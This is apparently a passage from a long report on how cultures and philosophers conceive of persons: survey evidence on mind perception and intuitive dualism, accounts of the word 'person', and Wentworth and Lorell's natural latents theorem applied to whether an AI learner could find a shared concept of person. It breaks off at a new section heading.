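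On the reductive reading, the doctrine disputes what a person is made of but leaves in place most judgements about who is addressed, blamed and helped. It is meant to make people favour themselves less. Vasubandhu thought that once bodhisattvas stopped believing in a basic difference between themselves and others, they could withdraw their self-love and care more about other people's suffering.

The monastic rules also rely on there being people to blame and to protect. A monk is expelled for murder if he intentionally kills someone he knows to be a living human being. Neither the monk nor his victim needs to have a lasting self for the rule to apply, so a monk who deliberately killed Nāgasena would be guilty of murder.

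## Intuitions about minds and bodies that cultures share

Some psychologists suspect that a gap between doctrine and intuition, like the one among the Tibetan monastics, exists everywhere. They think people's doctrines about persons differ, but that people share quick judgements about minds and bodies that nobody has to teach. If so, a Beng diviner talking about babies and an Ojibwe hunter talking about bears might draw on the same intuitions.

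To test whether cultures share intuitions about minds, researchers ask people what particular beings can do, such as whether a beetle gets hungry or a ghost can remember things. Asking about doctrines can't test this, because people may repeat what they have learned. Few societies have an official answer about beetles, so the pattern in the replies may show how people think about minds in general.

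### Experience and agency

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published the best-known survey of this kind in 2007. It covered 13 beings, as Tzelios, Williams and colleagues explain in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022). Eight were human, three were animals, and the other two were God and a robot. Respondents compared them in pairs, for example by judging which of the two was more able to feel pain.

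The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for capacities whose ratings rise and fall together. If the beings that score high on hunger also score high on pain, one underlying dimension may account for both. The analysis produced two dimensions, which they called experience and agency. *Mind Perception in HRI*, a later study of robots, lists the capacities in each:

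- **Experience:** hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy
- **Agency:** self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, thought and communication

*The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara, 2019) reports that North Americans describe God as having a great deal of agency, such as thinking, remembering and knowing right from wrong, but almost no experience, such as hunger. People can therefore see a being as high in one and low in the other.

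The number of dimensions researchers find in how people think about minds depends partly on the questions they ask. In 2017 a Stanford team led by Kara Weisman asked about 40 capacities and found that Americans divided mental life into three parts, which the team called body, heart and mind (Stanford University's *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life*). All these respondents lived in Western countries or used the internet in English, so the results could not show whether other people divide up the mind the same way.

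### Five countries

In a study published in 2021, Weisman and a group of anthropologists and psychologists put the questions to 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Each participant judged one of ten beings on 23 capacities. The beings included a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost, according to UMass Amherst.

At every site, among both adults and children, abilities such as memory and thought were grouped separately from sensations such as hunger and pain. This is the best evidence so far that people in very different places sort mental capacities similarly. Christian teaching about the soul can't be the whole explanation. *To Believe Is Not to Think*, a study from the same project, reports that its participants in Thailand were Buddhists and those in China had no religious affiliation.

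People varied much more in how they classified social and emotional abilities, such as feeling love or guilt. Depending on their age and where they lived, participants grouped these abilities with the body, with the mind or separately from both. Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu grouped emotions with thinking and perceiving, while Americans kept them apart. Children resembled the adults around them most in separating thought from sensation, and least in where they put emotions. This suggests that children learn where emotions belong later, from other people. But a six-year-old has already had years to learn from adults, so the early agreement about thought and sensation need not be innate.

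To explain the differences, the researchers suggested that ideas about the mind in Ghana reflect a need to protect private thoughts from malevolent people, and that those in Vanuatu reflect a need for social harmony. These explanations fit what anthropologists on the team had observed, but the factor analysis of answers to questions about beetles and ghosts did not test them.

Malle (2021), in *What the mind is*, suspects that adults in Ghana and Vanuatu would have separated emotion from thought if the survey had given them moral capacities to contrast with both. The 23 capacities did not include moral ones or the ability to understand other people's thoughts and feelings. In American studies that included such items, they formed a strong dimension of their own. If Malle is right, the cultures may be more alike than they appear in the survey.

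### When people think capacities appear

*How Does the Mind Grow?*, published in Psychological Science in 2026, reports when adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States think children acquire different capacities. In all six countries, the answers fell along two dimensions. Seeing, fear, hunger and pain belonged to the dimension of capacities thought to develop earlier, and reasoning, beliefs, self-restraint and pride to the dimension of those thought to develop later. The division also matched participants' views about which capacities come from nature and which from nurture.

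This division differs slightly from the one between experience and agency. Fear and pride both counted as experience in the 2007 survey, but here fear comes early and pride late. People may group capacities differently when they compare a dog with a robot than when they think about a child growing up.

The agreement is also less surprising because people in all six countries can watch babies cry long before they hear them reason. A harder test would include the Beng, who think newborns understand every language. They might still say that hunger develops before self-restraint, but they probably wouldn't say that understanding develops late.

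### Imagining life without a body

Intuitive dualism is the hypothesis that people everywhere naturally think of minds as separable from bodies. The psychologist Paul Bloom and others have used it to explain why so many societies believe in ghosts, spirit possession and an afterlife. It goes further than the claim that people distinguish mental capacities, such as memory, from bodily ones, such as hunger, because someone can make that distinction and still think that both stop at death.

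Many anthropologists think mind-body dualism is a local European idea that owes much to Descartes. They can point to peoples such as the Cashinahua of Peru and Brazil, who locate knowledge in parts of the body, including the skin, hands, ears and liver. For the Cashinahua, a bodily illness can damage a person's knowledge.

*Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Person-Body Reasoning* (Cohen, Burdett and colleagues, 2011) compared 147 people in an Oxford café with 154 people on Marajó Island, at the mouth of the Amazon. Most people on Marajó had little or no schooling. The researchers asked about a third of each group to imagine that they had left their bodies but were not dead, and to rate whether they could still do or feel each of 51 things, from 1 ("definitely no") to 6 ("definitely yes").

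The two groups ranked the capacities in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both thought they could still see, know and remember things without a body, but would be much less likely to feel itchy, feverish or bloated. They differed most over emotions. The British average for feeling angry was 4.54, compared with 3.20 on Marajó, with similar gaps for feeling scared, excited and disgusted. Weisman's team later found that emotions also varied most across their five countries.

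The remaining participants imagined that they had gone into a rock or a plant. The table gives the average ratings and separately lists the capacities that each group thought would clearly survive without a body.

| Group and capacities | No body | In a rock | In a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 30 that survive | 4.73 | 4.76 | 3.89 |
| Marajó, 22 that survive | 4.86 | 5.11 | 4.85 |
| Oxford, the other 21 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 3.48 |
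| Marajó, the other 29 | 3.30 | 4.02 | 3.86 |

British participants thought they would be less able to think and remember in a plant than with no body at all. Cohen and colleagues suggest that mentioning a living thing reminded them that thinking depends on biology, and that a plant's biology cannot support it. On Marajó, being in a plant did not lower these ratings, and being in even a rock raised the ratings for bodily sensations. The researchers went back to ask people about rocks and plants but could not explain these results.

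These results are good evidence that the two groups agree about which capacities depend most on a body. They are weaker evidence for intuitive dualism, because the instructions asked people to imagine that they had left their bodies and still existed. A materialist could accept this premise for the sake of the exercise and answer that remembering seems easier without a body than itching does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to establish whether dualism is people's default way of thinking.

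### Penny and the cake

In *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism*, Chudek, McNamara and colleagues (2013) used no such instructions and almost no language. They showed a cartoon to 180 Canadian children aged 2 to 10, and to 42 children and 38 adults from two villages on Yasawa, a remote Fijian island.

The cartoon introduces a pentagon called Penny who likes cake. In the last scene, a wall with a narrow gap stands between Penny and the cake, and the pentagon is too big to get through. It gives up and stops moving. A small triangle nearby, motionless until then, looks towards the cake and goes through the gap to reach it. The researchers asked participants to point to Penny. Anyone who pointed to the triangle seemed to think Penny had changed bodies.

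The proportion who chose the triangle ranged from about 10 to 70 per cent, depending on the version. Few people chose it if the pentagon had moved away from it before stopping. Many more did if the pentagon had moved towards it and the pentagon's eyes had then vanished and reappeared on the triangle. For the Canadian children, moving the eyes multiplied the odds of choosing the triangle by about eight. Moving a bow tie instead made no reliable difference, so participants were not simply following any shape that jumped from one body to the other.

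Canadians did not choose the triangle more often than Fijians, and older Canadian children did not choose it more often than younger ones. Both differences should have appeared if people learned dualism from Western culture. Among the Fijians, each additional year of formal schooling reduced the odds of choosing the triangle by about 20 per cent.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn dualism from Descartes through schooling. It doesn't show that people become dualists without being taught, because Fijian villagers can learn about spirits at home and in church. Willard and McNamara, who also worked in the Yasawa Islands, describe the villagers there as devout Christians, many of whom also talk about ancestral spirits. Also, a viewer of the cartoon who accepts that a pentagon likes cake may accept that it can turn into a triangle without having any view about whether human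 minds can leave human bodies.

### What stops at death

Most of the evidence for intuitive dualism comes from questions about the dead. People in many countries are more likely to say that a dead person still knows or loves things than that they still get hungry. The Vezo of Madagascar answered this way, and many psychologists have treated the difference as a sign of dualism.

In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, the evolutionary anthropologist H. Clark Barrett, with Bolyanatz and other colleagues, reported that people in six populations, including non-Western ones with varied beliefs, were more likely to say that mental functions continue after death than that bodily ones do. But in all six, most responses by most participants were not dualist. Someone who says that two of a dead man's seven mental functions continue and none of his bodily ones do, for example, shows the expected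 difference but still thinks that most of the man's mind has stopped. The researchers propose that people are "intuitive materialists", who assume by default that the mind stops with the body, although they can also think in dualist terms.

In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues tested the same question on 10,195 people in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother had just died. Half read that a doctor told Bill she was dead, and the other half read that a priest or another religious authority told him she was with God. Participants then answered yes or no to six questions about the grandmother. The table shows the percentage who said yes in some of the countries.

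| Country | Is hungry | Has a working brain | Hears Bill | Knows his favourite food | Wants to talk to him | Loves him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 27 | 34 | 50 | 63 | 82 |
| India | 28 | 42 | 52 | 65 | 59 | 73 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 43 | 50 | 52 | 69 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6 | 29 | 34 | 37 | 55 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 31 |
| Turkey | 2 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
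| All 24 countries | 5 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 59 |

Participants said that 47.4 per cent of the mental states continued after death, compared with 16.1 per cent of the bodily ones, which the researchers took to include hearing. The most common answer in 19 of the 24 countries was that all six states had stopped, but 61 per cent of all participants thought that at least one continued. Many of them said that love did, though someone who says that a dead grandmother still loves Bill may only mean to be kind about her.

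The figures describe the samples better than the countries. In Turkey, for example, three-quarters of the participants were men, and participants were not very religious on average. The Indian answers pose a different problem for a dualist interpretation. There, 42 per cent of participants said that the grandmother's brain still worked, and people who believe this are not imagining a mind that has left its body.

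The researchers also asked participants directly whether they believed in life after death. If people were intuitive dualists whatever they said they believed, many who denied an afterlife should still have said that something about the grandmother continued. Only 5.8 per cent of the whole sample denied an afterlife and gave such an answer, while 19.4 per cent believed in an afterlife at least to some extent but said that everything about her had stopped. An earlier study by Jesse Bering had found that over half of the people who denied an afterlife still thought that a dead person's higher mental states continued. In this much larger sample, fewer than a quarter of those who denied an afterlife said that anything continued.

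Belief in an afterlife is common when pollsters ask about it directly. In a 2025 survey of 36 countries, a median of 64 per cent of adults said there is definitely or probably life after death (Religion News Service's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries*). Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about the afterlife* (2025) reports that people were generally less likely to say ancestral spirits can help or harm them. Belief in an afterlife seems to be more widespread than the intuitions it supposedly grew from.

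People answering a survey have time to remember their biology lessons, so their answers may not reveal their first thoughts. Defenders of intuitive dualism can raise this objection, but it applies equally to the surveys that made dualism look universal. *How to tell a dualist?* suggests that people's intuitions follow several weak rules that can override one another, which would explain why they imagine minds that leave their bodies but also ghosts that get hungry. To test this, researchers would have to predict which rule will override the others in a given situation.

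Barrett and colleagues' conclusion fits the evidence better than either extreme. People in Oxford, on Marajó and on Yasawa could all imagine a mind without its usual body when a story or cartoon encouraged them to. Without much encouragement, most people in most places seem to assume that most mental processes stop at death.

### What the surveys can detect

The surveys of living beings are also limited by what researchers include. A factor analysis can only group the capacities they put into it, as Malle's objection about morality shows, and the choice of beings matters just as much. In four studies in Sydney, Tzelios and colleagues had students rate at least 40 beings, ranging from a fertilised egg and a cockroach to Google and the United Nations. A single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed one, accounted for 80 to 85 per cent of the variation.

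This doesn't show that the students failed to distinguish thought from sensation. An adult human has almost every capacity and a chair has none, so if a list of entities contains many such extremes, the ratings of all the capacities will rise and fall together. Ghosts and phones help separate the dimensions because people may think ghosts and phones can remember things but not feel hungry. Tzelios and colleagues also used only 11 capacities across the four studies, and acknowledge that a longer list of capacities might have produced more dimensions. The method of rating seems to matter less. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, did not ask directly about capacities such as hunger and still found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence.

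Translation is harder to deal with. Willard and McNamara simplified some of the 2007 questions so that they would work in Fijian and Fiji-Hindi, then checked the translations by having assistants translate them back into English. Americans and Canadians rated the human mind along the usual two dimensions, but Fijians' ratings fell along three. Fijians separated planning and thinking from capacities that concern other people, such as knowing right from wrong and understanding feelings. They may really think about minds differently. But their answers were also noisier, perhaps because some participants had never used a rating scale, and noise can make a single dimension look like more than one.

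The surveys have also reached few small communities like those anthropologists usually study. Willard and McNamara questioned every willing adult in a Yasawa village but had only 77 people, too few to analyse separately. Most of their Fijian participants were of Indian descent and lived in or near towns. *How Does the Mind Grow?* covered six countries but included no people who, like the Gusii, think children have no sense until six or seven.

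### Which beings have minds, and which have claims

People can agree about which capacities go together and still disagree about which beings have them. The Christians in Willard and McNamara's Yasawa village rated God as having more experience than human beings, while North Americans, many of whom worship the same God, rated him as having very little. Fijian Hindus, who feed and clothe their gods, rated them as roughly similar to humans in basic needs such as hunger. The Ngöbe disagreed with American students about whether the ocean can remember or feel, although both groups understood the questions.

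People can agree about a being's mind and still differ on how to treat it. In Yasawa and many other Pacific communities, people consider it rude or pointless to guess what others are thinking. Villagers in Yasawa judge someone who takes another person's bag by mistake about as harshly as a thief, and more harshly than someone who tries to steal a bag and fails. They can tell an accident from a theft, but they give the difference less weight than North Americans do when assigning blame.

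None of the surveys of mental capacities measured who has standing, and their results are a poor guide to it. The Sydney students rated a dead person near the bottom of the scale, along with a rock and a chair, but they would presumably still object if someone disposed of a dead relative's body like an old chair.

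## One concept of person or several

People who disagree about whether a newborn or an ancestor is a person may hold rival views about the same thing, or they may just mean different things by "person". If an American says that football players carry the ball in their hands and an Englishman denies it, they are talking about different sports. In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing such cases by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "football", the American and the Englishman have nothing to dispute. Two people who disagree about whether a tax is just could avoid the word "just" and still argue about who ought to pay.

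### Concepts and conceptions

Philosophers explain lasting disputes of this sort by distinguishing a concept from rival conceptions of it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that justice has a constant part, the rule to treat like cases alike and different cases differently. People who accept this rule can still disagree about which likenesses matter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the shared part the concept of justice and the competing ways to fill it in conceptions of justice. For Rawls, these conceptions belong to one concept because they all have the same role of assigning rights and duties and settling competing claims.

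In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) asked how to tell such a dispute from a confusion over words. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, without points or judges. Each team specialises in speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, and its supporters call it the champions because they think it plays the game best. A sceptic could say that a team trying to bowl fast and a team trying to bowl straight are not competing. Gallie answered that the teams are competing for the same title if they all developed their styles by imitating the same earlier team, or tradition of teams, and still accept it as the model of how to play. In that case, they disagree about which features of the earlier play mattered most.

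Gallie's examples were art, democracy and Christian doctrine. The American dispute over the fetus also fits his description, since both sides inherited the word "person" from the same legal and religious traditions and each knows that the other uses it differently. A comparison between Americans and the Netsilik fits less well. The two groups did not learn whom to count as a person by imitating a common model, and for most of their history neither knew whom the other counted. A defender of the comparison could propose that ordinary living adults are the common model, because every community counts some of its adults as persons and can compare newborns, ancestors and bears with them. That would give people shared examples, but not the shared authority that Gallie required.

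### Four accounts of the word

The simplest account is that there is one concept of a person and many conceptions of it. On this view, everyone means something like "a being that is someone", but communities differ over what makes a being someone. The account would gain support if people from different communities could argue about whether a newborn is a person and recognise each other's reasons as relevant, even if neither side changed its mind.

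On a cluster account, persons need not all have any one feature in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that chess, patience and ball games have no single feature that makes them all games, only overlapping resemblances. Similarly, a person might be any being with enough features from a list that includes a human body, feelings, speech, a name, relatives and responsibility for its actions. If so, speakers should agree quickly that a healthy adult is a person and hesitate more over beings with fewer of these features, and no one feature should decide every case.

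"Person" could also be one word for several distinct but related concepts. Evidence for this would be that people's answers vary independently when researchers ask separately whether a being has a mind, whether it has standing and what it consists of. The court that tried Amy and the parliament that made the Whanganui River a legal person both decided about standing without relying on a view about minds, which supports this account.

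Finally, "person" may be a status term, like "guest". A guest is whoever a host has taken in and ought to look after, so the role stays the same while the people who hold it differ from house to house. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett considers an extreme version in which "person" is only a "free-floating honorific", like "chic", which applies to those who can get themselves considered chic by others who consider themselves chic. Dennett thought being a person was partly like this, but he looked for further conditions.

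It would support the status account if communities made persons by a recognised act, and if the same consequences followed wherever they did so. Naming rites are good evidence of such an act, but the consequences vary more. Among the Netsilik, killing a baby counted as murder once the baby had a name, whereas a Tallensi man who completes his personhood receives offerings after his death. The consequences can vary even within one legal system. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persons*, corporations in the United States have rights to equal protection and freedom of the press, but some rulings have denied them the right to avoid incriminating themselves. A defender of the status account therefore has to describe the role that all persons share very loosely, perhaps as having some recognised place among others.

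### Strawson's argument for a basic concept

P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) contains the best-known argument that the person is a basic concept. Strawson thought the concept belonged to a "massive central core of human thinking which has no history" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*). Mauss's earlier lecture had traced the history of the same concept.

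Strawson began with the fact that people ascribe experiences to themselves. A woman who thinks "I am happy" must understand "happy" as a word she could also apply to others. To do that, she has to be able to pick them out. She could not do this if they were minds without bodies, because they would have no location to distinguish them from one another. So whatever is happy must also have a position and a weight.

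Strawson called the concept of a person primitive, meaning that people do not build it from an idea of a mind and an idea of a body. *Strawson's Concept of Person* quotes his further claim that the idea of a pure consciousness can exist only as a secondary one, which has to be explained in terms of persons. If he was right, Vezo villagers who say that a dead man misses his children are using an idea that depends on their concept of living people with bodies.

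Philosophers have questioned several steps of the argument. For example, someone might understand that others could be happy without being able to identify any of them. In *‘Persons’ and Persons*, Snowdon doubts some of Strawson's main arguments but accepts that Strawson accurately described how people think of themselves.

Even if Strawson's argument works, the concept of a person it supports is very broad. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1971 that many animals have both mental and physical properties. A dog weighs something and gets hungry, so it would count as a person. Some Ojibwe hunters might accept a similar result for bears, but most European philosophers would not. The argument is best read as showing that people share a concept of a minded being with a body. Slaveholders had this concept too, but still did not recognise the claims of the people they owned.

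### Rorty's seven functions

The philosopher Amélie Rorty argued that people want the word "person" to do more than any single concept could. In a passage that Cardoso de Castro (2020), in *Oksenberg Rorty*, reproduces, she lists seven functions that the heirs of Jewish, Christian, Renaissance, Enlightenment and Romantic thought expect the concept to serve:

- to guarantee a respect that nobody can lose through illness, poverty, wickedness or senility
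- to determine who has legal liability, legal responsibilities and the rights of a citizen
- to pick out autonomous agents, who can step back from their beliefs and desires and evaluate them
- to identify people by the roles they play in one another's lives
- to set a standard for the shape of a life
- to provide a biological unit that sustains and defends itself
- to refer to the subject of experience, the "I"

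Rorty contrasts persons with different beings depending on what the concept of a person is used for. For legal liability, the contrast is with people such as the insane and the senile. For legal responsibilities it includes minors, and for citizenship it may include foreigners, slaves, exiles and fetuses. An old man with severe dementia, for example, keeps his claim to respect, but he is no longer liable for what he does and can't evaluate his own desires. If one concept had to serve all these purposes, he would be both a person and not a person.

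Someone who believes in a single concept of person can reply that the old man is a person throughout, and that a person may have or lack liability and autonomy. A court reasons this way when it appoints a guardian for him. This avoids the contradiction, but each such reply makes optional another feature that people expected "person" to include, so calling someone a person implies less.

Rorty thought some of the functions were related. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Marginalian (2016), she wrote that the idea of action connects the theatrical and legal sources of "person," because someone who chooses and acts is also liable.

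Rorty's list describes Western expectations, but in *What Is the Self?* Baggini makes a similar point about the whole world. He thinks conceptions of the self vary because the question "What is the self?" contains several questions, and people in different times and places care about different ones.

Other philosophers have thought two concepts are enough. Sapontzis (1981) distinguished a metaphysical concept, which describes a kind of thing, from a moral one, which assigns rights, duties and respect. Dennett also began with this distinction. He noted that when people declare a man insane, they stop holding him accountable but usually still deal with him much as before, so in one sense they still treat him as a person.

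Dennett concluded that the metaphysical and moral notions of a person are two unstable points on one continuum, not two separate concepts. He set out six conditions for being a person in the moral sense. Persons are rational, others ascribe mental states to them and take a certain attitude towards them, they can return that attitude, they can speak, and they are conscious of themselves in a special way. He considered all six necessary, so he did not hold a cluster account. But he thought that real human beings only approximate this ideal and that any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary.

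### Words for "I", "you" and "someone"

If every language had words that meant exactly "I", "you" and "someone", this would be evidence of shared concepts beneath the different doctrines. In 1963 Joseph Greenberg proposed, from a sample of 30 languages, that every language distinguishes at least three grammatical persons: the speaker, the addressee and others. Many languages have no separate words for "he" and "she", but their speakers can say something like "this someone".

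The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard claim to have found 65 meanings, called semantic primes, that are too simple to define and have exact equivalents in every language. The primes include "I", "you" (addressed to one person), "someone" and "people". Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes*, named after the linguists' Natural Semantic Metalanguage approach, lists phrases in which each prime should be usable, such as "this someone" and "something bad can happen to you".

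In a 2009 article, Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson objected that sign languages lack pronouns and use pointing instead. A signer who points to her own chest might mean only "this person here". In *I and Thou* (2022), Wierzbicka replies that this can't explain how signers quote other people. In British Sign Language, a signer can report that a boy said, "Are you looking for me?" She points at herself for "me", but the sign refers to the boy, so it must mean "I".

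Two other reported exceptions are weak. The linguist Daniel Everett wrote in 2005 that the language of the Wari' of Brazil has no distinction between first and second person. But the grammar he had published with Barbara Kern in 1997 gives *wata'* for "I" and *wum* for "you". Don Laycock reported that Morwap, a language of New Guinea, might have one word for "I" and another for everybody else. He had worked through Malay, which he did not speak well, and he warned that his data were unreliable.

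Wierzbicka's replies are better evidence that all languages have words for "I" and "you" than that these words mean exactly the same thing. A Thai speaker chooses between several words for "I" according to sex, rank and politeness, and it is debatable whether any of them means just what the English word does. Her method also leaves much room for interpretation. She treats the English "you" as having two meanings, singular and plural, because speakers distinguish "yourself" from "yourselves". In the chart, one prime can have several forms, such as "other" and "else". Each decision is reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what would count as a language without a particular prime.

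Researchers have also tested the full list in only a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Goddard (2008), in *Lexico-Semantic Universals*, assessed about 100 proposed universals, including the primes and words such as "mother", "tree" and "water". He found the primes much stronger candidates than some of the others, but called his sample relatively small and his conclusion preliminary.

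Even if "someone" translates exactly, that doesn't settle which beings are someone. If the word has no definition, as Wierzbicka and Goddard hold, then knowing its meaning doesn't give speakers a list of conditions to check a newborn against. English speakers all have the word and still disagree about whether an embryo is someone. They do share an understanding of what they can say about someone, for instance that someone does, says and wants things.

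*The Concept of a Person*, from Washington University in St. Louis, outlines the related proposal that we can identify persons by considering when the question "Who?" applies. An ethnographer could listen for whether people ask who or what is crying in the next room. Grammar might mislead her, but she would learn how people talk when nobody has asked them for a theory. She would learn less about standing, since the Beng treat babies as a "who" but hold no funeral for the youngest.

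### Two villages and a three-day-old baby

Two hypothetical neighbouring villages speak the same language. People in the upper village count a baby as a person from birth, while those in the lower village wait until it is named on the eighth day. A visitor from the upper village says that a three-day-old baby in the lower one is a person, but the baby's grandmother says that it isn't one yet. They agree that the baby is healthy, gets hungry and can't understand speech.

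| Account of "person" | Do they disagree? | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, many conceptions | Yes, about what makes a being someone | At most one of them |
| Cluster of features | Only about where to draw a line | Neither is mistaken, because the baby is a borderline case |
| Several concepts | Not if he means a being that can feel and she means a member of the village | Both |
| Status term | Yes, about the lower village's rules | The grandmother |

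On the status account, the visitor is mistaken in the same way as a traveller who insists that an 18-year-old is legally an adult in a country where adulthood starts at 20. The visitor can still argue that the lower village should grant babies the status of person sooner. But he can't say that the village has overlooked a person unless communities discover who is a person rather than decide it.

More facts about the villages could favour one account over another. If the grandmother says each village has its own customs, she is treating "person" as a status. If she says the people in the upper village are wrong because they don't understand where babies come from, she and the visitor probably have rival conceptions of one concept. If she hesitates and says the baby is a person in some ways, the cluster account looks better.

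Chalmers's test gives a mixed result. If the visitor and the grandmother stop using the word "person", they have no dispute about the baby's mind or body. But suppose the baby's father comes from the upper village and its mother from the lower one, and the baby dies on the fourth day. The father's family wants a funeral and the mother's family does not. They would still disagree without the word "person", and they would have to decide what to do with the body.

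## Whether an AI learner could find a shared referent

Suppose the two families ask an AI system whether the dead baby was a person. Its answer will depend on whether it has learned one village's rule, both rules, or something that underlies both from human speech and conduct. A shared referent would be a single thing in the world that different communities' words for "person" all refer to. If there is one, a system might find it even though the people it learned from disagree about newborns, rivers and the dead.

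### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that different minds in the same world tend to form the same concepts. An abstraction is a summary that drops most details about a thing and keeps those that help to predict other things. An engineer predicting how a gear will move the rest of a machine needs to know the gear's angle but not the positions of its atoms. If some summaries are much more useful than others, people and neural networks should both learn the useful ones. Someone from the tropics who has no concept of snow will probably recognize it as a distinct kind of thing soon after first seeing it.

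The hypothesis matters to anyone who wants an AI system to respect persons. Developers can train a system on examples, but many rules fit the same examples. A system that learned to respect anything that talks like an adult would handle most cases correctly but fail with an infant. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the mathematics of shared concepts as a way to connect a network's internal concepts with human ones. If "person" is a natural abstraction, a capable system has probably already formed the concept, and developers only need to locate it. If the word covers several things, they also have to choose among them.

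### Wentworth and Lorell's theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one mind can be sure that another has a counterpart of its concept. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out most of the things it could mean before hearing it. But two models can make identical predictions and still have very different internal structures, so the success of language does not guarantee that concepts match.

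The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain what they observe by means of latents, which are variables they cannot observe directly. It makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement on predictions.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about other things.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Once the latent Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

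The bias of a loaded die meets the second condition. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing more from them.

Alice's latent is "natural" if it also meets a third condition, redundancy, which requires that the latent can be worked out from any single observation. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, because any patch shows the colour. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions, because it can be worked out from any sizeable portion of the gas, and distant portions have nothing else in common.

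If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must determine it. X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent, so they share that information, and Bob's latent must account for everything they share. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse. Because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

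Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Uncertainty here is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Given Bob's latent, the uncertainty about Alice's is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error.

### When predictions differ slightly

The theorem allows less room for differences in prediction. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, describes a communication channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, but Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and Bob's is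 empty.

Commenters on the post doubted that realistic learners would differ in this way. Alice and Bob disagree almost completely about the channel, but the measure makes the gap look small because 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them to the other's view. Wentworth and Lorell have found partial fixes, but they acknowledged in the discussion of the post version of *Natural Latents* that the theorem can still fail when learners agree only approximately.

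Communities that disagree about who or what counts as a person often predict different events. For example, a Tallensi elder expects illness to follow a neglected offering, while a sceptical visitor does not. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that they share a concept of whatever sends the illness. They can still agree about who will make offerings at which shrine, and the theorem can apply to that part of the world alone.

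### Learning who has a name

An imaginary village, invented for this report, shows how a learner could discover a status that no physical examination reveals. Half of a group of infants in the village have received names. Parents choose the naming day for reasons unrelated to an infant's size, age or health, so examining only an infant's body leaves one full bit of uncertainty about whether the infant has been named.

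The relatives usually greet infants who have names and ignore those who don't, but one act in ten is misleading. For example, an uncle may forget that the ceremony has taken place. After one act, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bit. The table shows how it falls with more acts if the relatives' mistakes are independent.

| What the learner observes | Uncertainty left (bits) | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
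|---|---|---|
| The infant's body | 1.00 | 50% |
| One act by a relative | 0.47 | 10% |
| Two acts | 0.26 | 10% |
| Three acts | 0.14 | 2.8% |
| Five acts | 0.04 | 0.9% |

A second act doesn't improve the learner's best guess, because when the two acts conflict, the learner is back where it started. But it does show the learner which cases are doubtful.

Suppose one learner watches five acts by the mother's relatives and five by the father's. Having a name explains why the two families behave alike towards the same infant, so it meets the mediation condition. Either family's conduct reveals it to within 0.04 bit, so it nearly meets the redundancy condition. Any other learner that makes the same predictions about both families, and can fully explain why they agree, must have a latent that determines whether an infant has a name to within about 0.09 bit. That learner might never have seen or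 heard of a naming ceremony. With only one act from each family, the limit would be 0.94 bit, which guarantees almost nothing.

The example works only if the two families make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same gossip, a false rumour will mislead them both, and the best explanation of their conduct will be what people believe about the infant, which may differ from what happened at the ceremony.

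Two posts from 2026 suggest that some mismatch is normal. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* shows that one per cent of noise can remove everything two observers could both work out with certainty, while leaving most of the statistical connection between their observations. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* uses the example of two people watching a room through different cameras. For one standard kind of noisy data, a concept that fully explains the agreement between the two pictures can't be determined from one picture alone, and about half a bit of uncertainty remains even when the pictures are nearly identical. A grandmother who carries infants and a system that reads about them have much less similar views than two cameras in one room, so nobody should expect their concepts to match exactly.

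### A village with another rule

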